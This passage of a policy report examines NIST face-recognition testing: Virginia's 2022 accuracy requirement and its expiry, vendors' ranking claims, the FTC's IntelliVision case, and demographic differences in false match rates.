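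The choice is still defensible, because detectives often use the software this way, but it means that protection against false matches has to come from people rather than from the NIST score. The act provided some of that protection by requiring the State Police to write a model policy that has a second examiner confirm initial findings, and by keeping matches out of warrant affidavits. The division also warned police that fair outcomes depend on trained examiners and sound investigation as well as accurate algorithms.

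Some officials may have believed the rule on demographic differences was stricter than it was. A training document for prosecutors and police, the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), summarizes the act as requiring 98 percent true positives "across all demographic groups". The act applies the 98 percent figure to a whole dataset and requires only that differences between groups be "minimal". Because it doesn't define "minimal", its rule is harder to check than the one in the summary.

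### The argument for a minimum

Supporters wanted a minimum standard to keep untested and inaccurate products away from the police. The Security Industry Association argued that federal agencies already relied on NIST's test for sensitive uses. It added that the test included investigation searches of up to 12 million images, at least as many as any police department was likely to have in its gallery. It conceded that NIST had not designed the program to set or certify an accuracy standard.

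The argument is strongest for small departments, which might have relied on the vendor's own figures if there were no state rule. Police in Norfolk and Virginia Beach had tried Clearview AI before the 2021 ban, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept. launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*. Under the 2022 act, a department could use a list to rule out any company that had never submitted its software to NIST for testing. This is useful because some developers in NIST's tables do much worse than others.

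The floor does less to distinguish among the products that meet it. On mugshots, a limit of 2 percent allows software that misses more than four times as many people as the median developer's in NIST's verification table, and ten times as many as the best. The legislature set that limit in 2022. A department that treated the list as a ranking would have misjudged the products on it.

Supporters also cited experience. Christian Quinn, a retired police major from Northern Virginia, told a committee that police had used face recognition in thousands of cases with no misidentifications. Those searches took place before the floor existed, so his testimony supports using the technology more than it supports the floor. His claim is also hard to check, since detectives may never learn that a lead they dropped was wrong. Insurance Journal reports that Delegate Marcia Price, an opponent, cited the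 arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly accused after a false match from grainy camera footage. A minimum score on good photographs might not have prevented his arrest.

### Updates after approval

The State Police reports show how weak the link can be between a NIST result and a working system. For 2022, the Virginia State Police reported having Face Plus Case Management, a product sold by DataWorks Plus. It used version RankOne-014 of a face-recognition algorithm from another company, Rank One Computing. The State Police also reported that algorithms "are automatically updated during routine system maintenance".

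The force was using version RankOne-015 when it stopped using the product in March 2024, according to the Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2024*. Neither report gives the date of the update. A later state review lists the 2023 version as "RankOne-01", which looks like a misprint and could mean either version.

Updates often make an algorithm more accurate, but NIST's score and the department's threshold were based on the old version. If updates install automatically, a department can switch from a tested algorithm to an untested one without deciding to. The annual results that the act required from vendors would reveal this only after some months.

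The purchasing division's 2025 directive addressed part of the problem by approving specific versions and telling police to confirm with the vendor that theirs met the accuracy requirement. This is a sensible precaution, but it relies on the vendor's word because NIST doesn't release the files it tests. With automatic updates, police would also have to ask again after every maintenance visit.

In their reports for 2022 and 2024, the State Police supported their accuracy claims with a link to NIST's verification results. Both reports also state that any search would use the state's mugshot repository, which makes it an identification task. The reports describe NIST's work as periodic "quality assurance testing", though NIST had tested an algorithm submitted by Rank One and had never examined the system the State Police were running.

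None of this affected an investigation, because the State Police reported no searches in 2022, 2023 or 2024. The Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) again reports zero searches and states that the force has not started using a replacement product. Leftwich had told legislators in March 2022 that the State Police were using the technology. They had it but recorded no searches that year.

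### What the 2025 review found

The act required the state's Department of Criminal Justice Services to study how police used face recognition and to report by November 2025. Legislators wanted recommendations on training, second examiners and the accuracy of identifications across demographic groups. The agency looked for the annual reports that police had to publish and found no local or campus police department that had reported any use in 2023 or 2024.

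It then surveyed 199 departments to find out why. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) analyzes 154 usable replies. Of these departments, 151 had not used face recognition and three had. Two of the three had kept their searches out of the public record to protect ongoing investigations, as the act allowed. The third did not know it had to report.

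Lack of money was the most common obstacle. Of the 132 departments that had never considered the technology, 67 said they lacked the funds, 57 had never thought about it and 37 lacked the staff. Only a few blamed the reporting rules or the model policy. One department complained that the legal requirements were "a moving target" and said it would not spend tax money on "unknown moves by the legislature". Another said it could get access through partner agencies if it needed to.

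The survey did not list the NIST requirement as a possible reason, so it can't show whether the requirement kept any product out of use. The results do suggest that the requirement was not the main reason for the low numbers. After two years, the system Virginia had designed for learning how approved software performed in police work had produced no usage data, so the department made no recommendations.

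Use began to rise slightly after the review period. On June 1, 2025, police in Bristol, a city of fewer than 20,000 people, started a program that uses Clearview AI through a LexisNexis account. Biometric Update reports that only two employees may run searches and that the police chief wants officers to treat a result like an anonymous tip. The division's list includes clearviewai-001. But Clearview AI searches a huge collection of photographs from the internet, so it is debatable whether NIST's mugshot and visa datasets are "relevant" to what Bristol bought.

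### Since July 2026

The 2022 act was set to expire on July 1, 2026, eight months after the review was due. The Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council lists it among the laws expiring in 2026 and lists no replacement among the new laws from that year's session.

The 2021 rule returned when the act expired. As of July 17, 2026, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* again forbids campus police to buy or deploy face recognition unless a statute expressly authorizes it. That statute must give the department exclusive control of the technology and require a warrant for access to its data. The 2022 act had replaced the same wording for local police, so the rule applies to them again too. Bristol received approval a year earlier but can no longer use Clearview AI unless another statute expressly authorizes its program.

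The 2021 ban never covered the State Police, and the section that regulated them, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, was new in 2022 and had no earlier version to return to. When it expired, the State Police were no longer bound by the NIST requirement, the 98 percent minimum, the ban on live tracking, or the rule against using matches in warrant affidavits. A more general section, the Code of Virginia's *Surveillance technology reporting by state and local law-enforcement agencies and sheriff's departments*, was still in the code in August 2026. Its definition of surveillance technology seems broad enough to include face recognition, but the section deals with reporting and sets no accuracy standard.

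## How did vendors respond?

Companies had good reason to seek a NIST score once it could affect who sold software to the FBI or the police. The industry's software became far more accurate, and many companies advertised their results, sometimes misleadingly. The rules let a company submit software that differs from what it sells, though there is little public evidence that anyone has exploited this. Some companies stayed out of the test or argued that it measured the wrong thing.

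### How far error rates fell

No single series of results runs from 2002 to 2026, because NIST changed the photographs, galleries and thresholds as the software improved. Each row of this table covers one kind of task, and figures from different rows are not comparable.

| Task | Share of people missed |
|---|---|
| Verification at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 | 20% (2002), 1% (2006), 0.26% (2010) |
| Search of 1.6 million people, right person not first on the list | 5% (2010), 4.1% (2013), 0.23% (2018) |
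| Search of 1.6 million people at an FPIR of 0.1% | 9.7% (2013), 1.6% (2018) |
| Search of 12 million people in mugshots, with a threshold | 0.07% (2025), 0.06% (2026) |

The verification figures, which NIST engineer Jonathon Phillips gave to Campus ID News, continue an older trend of improvement. Jackson's *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (2007) reports that the only algorithm in a 1993 test missed 79 people in 100, while the software of 1997 missed 54 at the same false match rate. The later figures apply to easy photographs. Phillips, Grother and Micheals describe error rates below 1 percent in 2006 and 2010 for front-facing photographs in studio-like lighting.

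The searches of 1.6 million people are the best evidence of progress. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) repeated the 2013 test exactly and found that the best algorithm of 2018 missed about one-twentieth as many people as the best of 2013. Because the test was the same, easier photographs can't explain the improvement. The figure for 2010 comes from NIST (2018).

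Results for 12 million people are harder to compare over time. In 2018 the best algorithm missed 10.7 percent of people at an FPIR of 0.1 percent. NEC (2021) announced 99.78 percent accuracy on 12 million people, which implies an error rate of 0.22 percent. Some of that nearly fifty-fold fall may reflect a looser threshold rather than better software. NEC (2025) reports that year's error rate at an FPIR of 0.3 percent, three times the 2018 setting, and NEC may have used the same setting in 2021.

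### The test or the technology?

Brian Martin, IDEMIA's research director, told Route Fifty in 2018 that face recognition would probably not have come so far without NIST's testing. "It makes everyone compete to make a better face recognition technology," he said.

The rival explanation is deep learning. Around the mid-2010s, developers replaced their older methods with convolutional neural networks, which learn to tell faces apart by training on many example images. Martin also credited these networks in the same interview. Grother and colleagues attribute the gains between 2013 and 2018 to them outright.

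The timing supports deep learning as the explanation. Between NIST's 2010 and 2013 tests of search algorithms, NEC reduced its misses by about 30 percent and the other active developers by around 10 percent. The twenty-fold improvement came after 2013. Companies were competing for NIST's rankings in both periods, so competition alone can't explain why the second brought so much more progress. By 2018 at least 28 developers had beaten the best algorithm of 2013, as one would expect if a powerful new method had become available to everybody.

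But error rates had already fallen about twenty-fold between 2002 and 2006, before deep learning reached the industry. During those years, a research program called the Face Recognition Grand Challenge gave developers a large set of photographs and a target of a tenfold improvement. Phillips (2009) reports that NIST's 2006 test confirmed at least a tenfold reduction in error rates for frontal faces in controlled lighting. This is decent evidence that a government program can speed up progress, but the program combined a test with free data, and today's FRTE offers developers no training photographs.

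NIST's test may still have made companies adopt deep learning sooner. Developers received technical feedback after the first phase of the 2018 test, in February, and by June some had cut their misses by up to a factor of five. But the field was moving fast and might have produced the same gains without NIST. The test probably also influenced which problems developers worked on. Academic researchers mostly used photographs from news and social media, and Grother and colleagues considered one leading academic benchmark too easy because it allowed very high false match rates. A company that wanted a good NIST score had to make the new networks work on mugshots, in huge galleries, with few false positives.

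No comparable industry developed without such a test, so nobody can measure the test's effect. NIST says its evaluations "have fostered improvements", but NIST runs the test and IDEMIA uses it to sell software, so neither is a neutral judge. Deep learning probably accounts for most of the gain after 2013, and Martin's claim is plausible if limited to how quickly companies put deep learning to use.

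### Nearly tied at the top

On the easier photographs, progress has almost stopped. Neurotechnology has kept its summary of NIST's verification results from March 2023 alongside the current one.

| Photographs compared | Lowest FNMR, March 2023 | Lowest FNMR, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| Visa with border | 0.16% | 0.14% |
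| Visa with border, heads at angles 45 degrees or more apart | 0.31% | 0.24% |

In a 2025 talk, *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Brendan Klare of ROC (formerly Rank One Computing) examined the slowdown by comparing the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. The two groups had about the same error rates on mugshots. The newer algorithms made about a third fewer errors on visa and border photographs, and fewer than a third as many when the angle of the head differed greatly between the two photographs being compared.

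Klare suspects that some of the remaining mugshot "errors" are not the software's fault. If all the best algorithms give the same wrong answer, a clerk may have attached the wrong name to a photograph. Other pairs may be too blurred to match, or may show identical twins. In 2018 NIST tested five of the more accurate algorithms on twins, and all five mistook identical twins for each other, as well as fraternal twins of the same sex. Developers can't do much about mislabeled photographs, so error rates may stop falling before they reach zero.

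Klare proposes testing verification at false match rates of one in 10 million and one in 100 million, at least ten times as strict as today's, because the best algorithms still differ noticeably in searches of large galleries.

Two algorithms that look identical in the mugshot verification test can still perform very differently in searches, because searching a large database requires a much lower false match rate. For a search of 12 million people to have an FPIR of 0.3 percent, the false match rate has to be roughly 0.003 divided by 12 million, or one in 4 billion. That is 40,000 times as strict as the verification test's rate of one in 100,000. Results at the stricter rate, unlike those at the looser one, depend on how an algorithm handles the rare strangers who look almost the same.

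A stricter test needs better data as well as more of it. A million photographs of different people make about 500 billion pairs, so a false match rate of one in 100 million allows only 5,000 false matches. If 2,500 people in the set appear under two names, up to half of the apparent false matches could be correct matches. This is a risk with police records. Grother and colleagues suspected that people with more than one identity in an older NIST dataset had distorted results at the strictest thresholds. Klare acknowledges the "large data burden" but not the problem of duplicate identities.

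Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, reported in August that the gaps in search accuracy between the leading vendors were also narrowing, and that vendors were competing on profile photographs and on how well their software handles large databases. Vendors still have room to improve on harder searches. IDEMIA Public Security says it cut its errors in searches with visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent in about a year.

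Klare concludes that dozens of suppliers are now accurate enough for agencies to choose on cost, customer support, hardware requirements and trustworthiness. That is good advice for a buyer who uses clear frontal photographs and has already ruled out the weaker suppliers, but bad advice for one who compares border photographs with each other, because the median developer is still far behind the best at that task.

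### How everyone can come first

Near-ties have not made companies any shyer about rankings. Three large suppliers announced first places within a year of one another.

| Company | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ROC, September 2025 | First among Western vendors in verification with visa and border photographs | Third in the world |
| NEC, March 2026 | "World's most accurate" | First in four of eight search categories, including 12 million people |
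| IDEMIA, August 2026 | First in all mugshot searches, including 12 million people, and in visa-border searches | A later version of the results, with a new algorithm |

All three claims can be true. ROC ranks first only when companies from other parts of the world are left out, though it discloses its global rank. NEC (2026) came first in half of the categories, based its headline claim on the search of 12 million people, and printed NIST's no-endorsement notice. IDEMIA and NEC both claim first place in that search, but NEC relied on results from February, and IDEMIA's announcement came six months later. A buyer who read only NEC's announcement that autumn would have been wrong about which company led.

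The choice of error measure can also change the winner. In the 2018 search of 12 million people, a Microsoft algorithm failed to rank the right person first in only 0.45 percent of searches. When the threshold was set for an FPIR of 0.1 percent, it missed the right person in 15.8 percent of searches, while an algorithm from another developer, SIAT, missed 10.7 percent. Companies can also cite less familiar measures. Paravision's *Proven accuracy across the product suite* claims the "lowest worst-case FMR globally", which compares algorithms by each one's false match rate for the demographic group where that rate is highest.

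An invented table shows how quickly first places multiply. Five companies have these miss rates:

| Company | Country | Mugshot | Border | Kiosk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | China | 0.20% | 0.28% | 3.6% |
| Birch | Japan | 0.19% | 0.35% | 3.9% |
| Cedar | France | 0.22% | 0.31% | 3.4% |
| Dogwood | United States | 0.23% | 0.33% | 4.1% |
| Elm | United States | 0.25% | 0.40% | 3.8% |

Worldwide, Birch is first on mugshots, Alder on border photographs and Cedar on kiosk photographs. If Alder, the Chinese company, is excluded, Cedar is also first on border photographs. Among American companies, Dogwood is first on mugshots and border photographs, and Elm on kiosk photographs. Three datasets and three groups of competitors produce nine first places, and every company has at least one. Elm can truthfully advertise the most accurate American software for kiosks, even though it is last worldwide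 on two of the three datasets.

NIST's tables offer many more combinations. NEC counts eight main categories for searches with a threshold, and the verification table has six. Across the same three groups of competitors, these 14 categories produce 42 first places, not counting investigation mode, search speed or differences between demographic groups. Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* could therefore report in 2020 that the company was first in the United States in eight of nine categories and first worldwide on profile photographs.

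Rankings by nationality are sometimes useful to buyers. The State Department wanted the most accurate software that was neither Russian nor Chinese, and the Air Force would consider only US-based companies. For these buyers, the best American or Western algorithm may be the best one they can buy. But such a ranking can go out of date as fast as any other. A year after ROC presented itself as the leading American supplier, Singal (2026) reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* that a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, had placed high on the 1:N leaderboard.

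Even a company's worldwide rank depends on which column of the results is used. One ROC algorithm ranked fourth on mugshots and 14th on photographs of heads at different angles, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. An algorithm from Entrust, an identity company, ranked anywhere from 131st to 181st in January 2026. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) correctly presents this as progress, since the previous version had ranked 289th in a column where the new one ranked 178th.

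NIST's website adds to the problem by sorting the verification table by results on visa and border photographs unless the reader chooses another column. Klare complains that most people treat this default order as the official ranking. In April 2025, only two companies were in the top ten on every dataset. The website listed one of them fifth, although it had the second-lowest average error. Ranking by average error would also be biased, because kiosk photographs produce by far the most errors and would dominate the average.

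Differences in error rate can also be tiny. NEC's error rate on a gallery of 12 million people was 0.07 percent in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, and 0.06 percent a year later. In 2018 NIST ran about 154,000 searches for people in that gallery. If it still ran that many, the improvement amounts to about 15 fewer errors. An agency would be unlikely to notice that difference and should probably give more weight to whether the test photographs resemble its own.

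### Old scores and false claims

FaceFirst, which sold face-recognition software to police, made a claim that was harder to defend. Its website advertised "an identification rate above 95%" in US government tests and called its technology the industry's finest. *Accuracy*, part of The Perpetual Line-Up study of police face recognition, traced the figure to a 2006 test. FaceFirst was still advertising it about ten years later. By then Cognitec, which supplied FaceFirst's algorithm, had surely changed the algorithm, and the tests had become harder.

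The company promised much less in its contracts. In a 2015 contract with the San Diego Association of Governments, which ran one of the country's largest police face-recognition systems, FaceFirst made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability of the product". San Diego's police therefore had a percentage from an old test but no promise that their own system would match it.

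San Francisco's police department had asked for more in 2009. Its request for proposals required an error rate of no more than 1 percent and copies of all the vendor's NIST results. After delivery, the winning system had to match or beat its relevant test results, and then pass regular tests for any decline. By contrast, when a company asked Los Angeles County how accurate the face recognition had to be, the county replied that it had no expectations and wanted vendors "to enlighten us".

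In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, over the company's advertising of its face-recognition software. IntelliVision sold the software to manufacturers, and its parent company built it into home security products. IntelliVision had told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market. Its website claimed the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on millions of faces.

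The FTC used NIST's public results to contest these claims. IntelliVision had submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and as of December 19, 2023, none ranked in the top 100 by false non-match rate. NIST's results also showed that the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no testing to support its claims of high accuracy and zero bias. It also alleged that the company had trained its software on images of only about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images.

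IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. According to the FTC, the final order, which the commissioners approved 5–0, bars the company from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing to support them.

The company had voluntarily submitted its software to NIST, and the published scores gave the FTC independent evidence against its advertising. This benefit of testing has little to do with purchasing. But the case does little to discourage selective claims, because a company that really is first among Western vendors on one dataset can cite a test result to support its claim.

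### The tested file and the product

There is little public evidence that vendors have submitted one algorithm to NIST and sold customers a worse one, and no well-documented case has come to light of a company doing so to mislead buyers. There is also little evidence that the tested and sold algorithms usually match. NIST described the algorithms in its 2018 search test as prototypes from companies' research laboratories, and NIST (2020) used the same description. A prototype may go on sale soon after testing or never be sold.

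Some vendors say they sell the same algorithms they submitted for testing. Rank One stated that the algorithm NIST had tested was the one in version 1.22 of its software kit, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. This is more useful to a buyer than a rank alone because it names the product, although the buyer still has only the vendor's word that the algorithms match.

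The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because hardly anyone could discover one. That would require comparing the file NIST tested with the product customers bought, and neither NIST nor the customers have both. A police department that gets worse results than it expected usually also has worse photographs than NIST's, so it can't easily tell whether the software is to blame.

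The better-documented mismatches involve old software or updates. FaceFirst advertised a result that was about a decade old, and the Virginia State Police had a system that updated its algorithm automatically. Neither case requires intent to deceive, but the difference in accuracy can be large. Some developers cut their misses by up to a factor of five between February and June 2018, so a customer with the February version could have been missing up to five times as many people as the June results indicated. Grother and colleagues advised users to check whether their installed algorithms were older than the tested prototypes and to ask suppliers for the latest version.

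Companies also have an ordinary commercial reason to sell a different version from the one they submitted to NIST. Some developers submitted several variants in 2018 to explore the trade-off between accuracy and speed. Turning one photograph into a template took anywhere from 50 milliseconds to nearly a second. A customer who processes millions of photographs might sensibly choose a fast version even if a slow one scored better. San Francisco's acceptance test deals with all of these possibilities because it measures the delivered system, whatever the vendor sent to NIST.

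### Companies that stayed out

NIST's 2018 search test covered most of the industry, but Grother and colleagues note that some companies claiming to do face recognition did not take part. Rank One later advised buyers to avoid several prominent vendors that had not submitted verification software for three years or more. Rank One competes with those vendors, but its advice has some merit because a company that has stopped submitting may have fallen behind, and its old score would not reflect that.

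Amazon was the best-known vendor that did not take part in NIST's test while selling face recognition to US police. In 2019 it said that the test could not easily examine a cloud service like its Rekognition. This was a real obstacle, because NIST tests a self-contained file that may not contact a server. But Microsoft also offered face recognition through its cloud, and the files it sent NIST were among the most accurate in the 2018 test. A cloud company could therefore take part if it was willing to package its software for NIST. Amazon's absence left police without a result they could compare with those of other suppliers, though it does not show that Rekognition was inaccurate.

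Oosto, which sells software for spotting people on live video, argues that NIST's test is irrelevant to its market. In *5 Limitations of NIST's FRVT Testing for Face Recognition Video Surveillance*, the company points out that NIST uses still photographs, mostly of people facing a camera at head height, while a casino or stadium has cameras on the ceiling, poor light, and crowds in which people block one another. Oosto considers the test a good way to compare vendors for border control but "wholly inadequate" for most live surveillance, and asks NIST to create a new one.

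Oosto is right about much of this, and NIST says that its 2018 search test did not cover recognition in video sequences. But Oosto overstates the gap when it calls video recognition fundamentally different from the technology that NIST tests. Grother and colleagues point out that some applications outside their test use the same core matching technology, so software that does badly on clear photographs is unlikely to do well on blurred video. A good score on photographs is much weaker evidence that software will do well on video. NIST had also evaluated recognition of faces in video separately and published the results in 2017. Klare, whose company does well in the existing test, wants NIST to add that video set to its continuing evaluation, so Oosto's request has support from a company with no reason to discredit the current rankings.

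Oosto also says its algorithms perform "exceptionally well" in bad conditions. If no independent test covers those conditions, buyers can't check that claim either.

FaceTec's more basic objection is that its software matches three-dimensional models of faces, while NIST's photographs are flat. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs* notes that Apple's Face ID has the same problem. FaceTec advertises a false acceptance rate of one in 125 million, far below the rates at which NIST compares verification software, but NIST has no data to test this claim.

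FaceTec has published its own test instead. The company says it used about 4 billion comparisons between different people, ten times as many as NIST's mugshot test, and kept the people in the test out of the training data. At a rate of one in 125 million, 4 billion comparisons would produce about 32 false matches, enough for a rough estimate. But FaceTec drew both the training and test groups at random from its own users, so the result may not apply to a different population. Other companies also can't run their software on the same data, so buyers can't use the test to compare products.

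FaceTec also objected when NIST proposed a test of software that detects spoofing, such as someone holding up a photograph of another person. It called the 2017 international standard behind the proposal outdated and asked NIST to include attacks that bypass the camera and feed a fake video into the system. Klare considers such attacks the biggest threat to identity checks on phones. Klare also points out that no ongoing benchmark compares how well suppliers match a selfie with a driver's license, although banks and government agencies widely use this technology.

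These objections matter more once buyers require NIST results. If a test is optional, FaceTec can explain why it has no score and offer other evidence. Under a rule like Virginia's or the FBI's, a company whose product doesn't fit the test can't sell it to the buyers that rule covers, however accurate it is. Exempting such products would fix this, but a company with poor software could then try to design its product so that the test doesn't apply.

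## What changed when the test reported errors by race, sex and age?

Vendors competed on error rates averaged across everyone in NIST's photographs. In December 2019 NIST published a study that broke the errors down by race or country of birth, sex and age. Many algorithms mistook one person for another at least ten times as often in some groups as in others. Some companies later narrowed these gaps, but the gaps remained in September 2026.

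### What an average can hide

Suppose an evaluator runs software on a million pairs of photographs, each pair showing two different people from the same group. The software wrongly matches 9 of the 900,000 pairs from group A and 21 of the 100,000 pairs from group B.

The overall false match rate is 30 in a million, but the rate is 10 in a million for group A and 210 in a million for group B. An airport whose travelers all came from group B would get false matches at seven times the overall rate.

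These gaps arise because a system normally uses one threshold for everybody. If the software gives pairs of strangers in one group higher similarity scores, more of those pairs reach the threshold and are wrongly matched. Two photographs of the same person in that group may also score higher, so the software may miss fewer true matches there. A ranking based on misses could then make the software look best for the people it most often confuses with one another.

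### The audits before NIST's study

Researchers had known since at least 2003 that face-recognition accuracy varied with age and sex. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made the issue much more widely known. It tested commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph and found them much less accurate on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. A 2019 follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the same kind of software.

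Both audits tested software that classifies a person's sex from one photograph, not face recognition software, which compares two photographs and has no built-in categories of people. An error rate for one task therefore doesn't apply to the other. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complain that people had widely cited the audits as evidence against recognition software. But they also call the audits a cautionary tale, because group membership had a sizeable effect on software that processes faces.

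The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested recognition by running photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition, which matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of color. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts the dispute that followed. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent, when Amazon recommended 99 percent for police. It added that a gallery with too many people of color would itself produce more false matches among them. The ACLU replied that a product with an inaccurate default setting and too little guidance was dangerous. A higher threshold would have removed some of the matches, but a police department might well leave the default in place.

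### What NIST found in 2019

NIST's study was far larger, testing 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the rest NIST used country of birth as a stand-in and limited that analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

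| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gap between groups | 10 to more than 100 times | Less than 3 times |
| Region of birth | Highest for West Africa, East Africa and East Asia; lowest for Eastern Europe | Higher for Africa and the Caribbean in border photographs |
| Race, in US mugshots | Highest for American Indians; elevated for African Americans and Asians | Higher for Asians and American Indians; lowest for African Americans |
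| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Higher for children and the elderly | Often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

In the mugshot results, the software missed African Americans least often but falsely matched them at an elevated rate, so a ranking by misses can be misleading. Grother and colleagues caution that the low miss rate might have nothing to do with race, because NIST had not yet checked whether some groups' photographs were taken further apart in time.

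Underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people, or a camera at the wrong height for a tall person, can make software miss a match. Better photography reduces those misses. But false positives varied widely between groups even in good portraits, so a buyer can't remove that gap by installing better cameras.

The algorithms also differed greatly from one another. Several that were developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. This suggests that the faces used in training affect error rates, although NIST did not investigate causes.

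In searches, algorithms from some developers, including IDEMIA and NEC, had no detectable gap in false positives. NEC's was among the most accurate NIST had tested. A search algorithm, unlike a verification algorithm, scores the probe against the whole gallery, and some developers use those scores to adjust the result. If a face looks fairly similar to hundreds of people in the gallery, for instance, the software can treat a high score for any one of them as weaker evidence of a match.

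Buolamwini called the study "a comprehensive rebuttal" of vendors and researchers who denied that bias was a problem, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. The study did rebut them, but the exceptions it found also showed that not every algorithm has the problem. In the January 2020 testimony *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, Romine told Congress not to think of the technology as either always accurate or always error-prone.

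### Who a false match harms

In verification, a false match lets in an impostor. NIST explains that if a pharmacy checks customers' faces before dispensing drugs, the pharmacist bears the loss from a fraud. Honest people in a group with many false matches are also less protected, because a stranger from the same group can more easily impersonate them.

In a search, a false match can harm someone who has done nothing. A stadium might check tens of thousands of visitors a day against a list of banned fans. Almost none of the visitors are on the list, so nearly every search risks accusing a bystander. But at a boarding gate, almost everyone belongs in the gallery, and a false match harms the airline.

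A search also magnifies a small gap. NIST gives the example of a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and the software never confuses a woman with a man. Multiplying each rate by the number of people gives an approximate FPIR:

Women: 20,000 × 0.00001 = 20%

Men: 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.8%

If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, about 200 of the women and 8 of the men will falsely match somebody in it. Women make up a fifth of the gallery but account for 96 percent of the false positives. According to NIST, this calculation applies to most search algorithms, but not to the significant minority that do more than run a series of separate comparisons.

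In investigation mode, the software always returns a full list of candidates, so the gap in its false positives between groups disappears. Whether innocent people from some groups come under suspicion more often then depends on who is in the gallery and how well reviewers tell the candidates apart. Grother and colleagues cite research suggesting that reviewers' accuracy varies with the race and sex of both the reviewers and the people in the photographs.

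### From a study to a regular table

Since 2017, NIST had been giving developers of verification software figures on these gaps, hoping they would close them. Grother and colleagues conceded that a developer's main incentive in the test was still to reduce misses overall. They planned to report accuracy in a way that would push developers toward equal false positive rates across groups.

NIST now publishes tables of false matches and misses by group. But the main verification ranking still depends on misses, so a developer doesn't rank higher for spreading its false matches more evenly across groups.

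Vendors also publicized the new figures. Biometric Update reported that Rank One published its 2020 results by worst-performing demographic group. In 2022 IDEMIA announced near-identical false match rates across groups and called its algorithm the fairest of the 100 most accurate, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. It also claimed to be more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competing algorithms. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security advertised a place in the "Top Tier in Fairness" for false positives in searches. The FTC also used the figures in its case against IntelliVision.

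As overall accuracy converges, fairness may become a more valuable selling point. In *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, Singal (2026) reported in August that competition was shifting partly toward demographic results. A month later, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leading companies had changed but the disparities remained.

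FAS calculated the gaps between groups in NIST's March 2025 verification results. Among the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was on average 23 times higher for people born in West Africa than for people born in Eastern Europe. It was 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35.

The gaps grow when race, sex and age combine. The best-performing algorithm wrongly matched about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. FAS calculates from the unrounded figures that the women's rate was 358 times the men's.

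NIST had set the threshold for an overall false match rate of about one in 33,000. Even the Eastern European men therefore had about twice the overall rate, probably because the overall rate includes many easy pairs, such as a young man and an old woman. A Homeland Security study cited by Grother and colleagues found a false positive rate about a hundred times higher for strangers of the same age, sex and race than for strangers paired at random. So the advertised rate can be too low for every group. This matters because a passport thief will probably choose a passport whose owner looks similar.

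### Did publication narrow the gaps?

FAS followed eight companies that had made some of the most accurate algorithms and had each submitted at least four versions. It compared false match rates by region of birth, sex and age. Toshiba, IDEMIA and ROC narrowed all three gaps over time, while SenseTime's widened. The other four had mixed results. The analysis measured how consistently each gap moved in one direction, not how far it moved. It also covered only companies near the top in accuracy, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the industry.

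ROC's Brendan Klare told FAS that NIST's evaluations had helped the company find and reduce some gaps between racial groups, which is the best evidence that publication helped. The earlier audits seem to have had a similar effect. After *Gender Shades*, Microsoft quickly improved its sex classification for Black women by balancing its training data.

But SenseTime could read the same tables as ROC, and SenseTime's gaps grew. Developers had also been receiving NIST's figures for two years when the 2019 study found such large gaps. Some companies had already equalized false positives in searches by then, so the study can't have caused their success.

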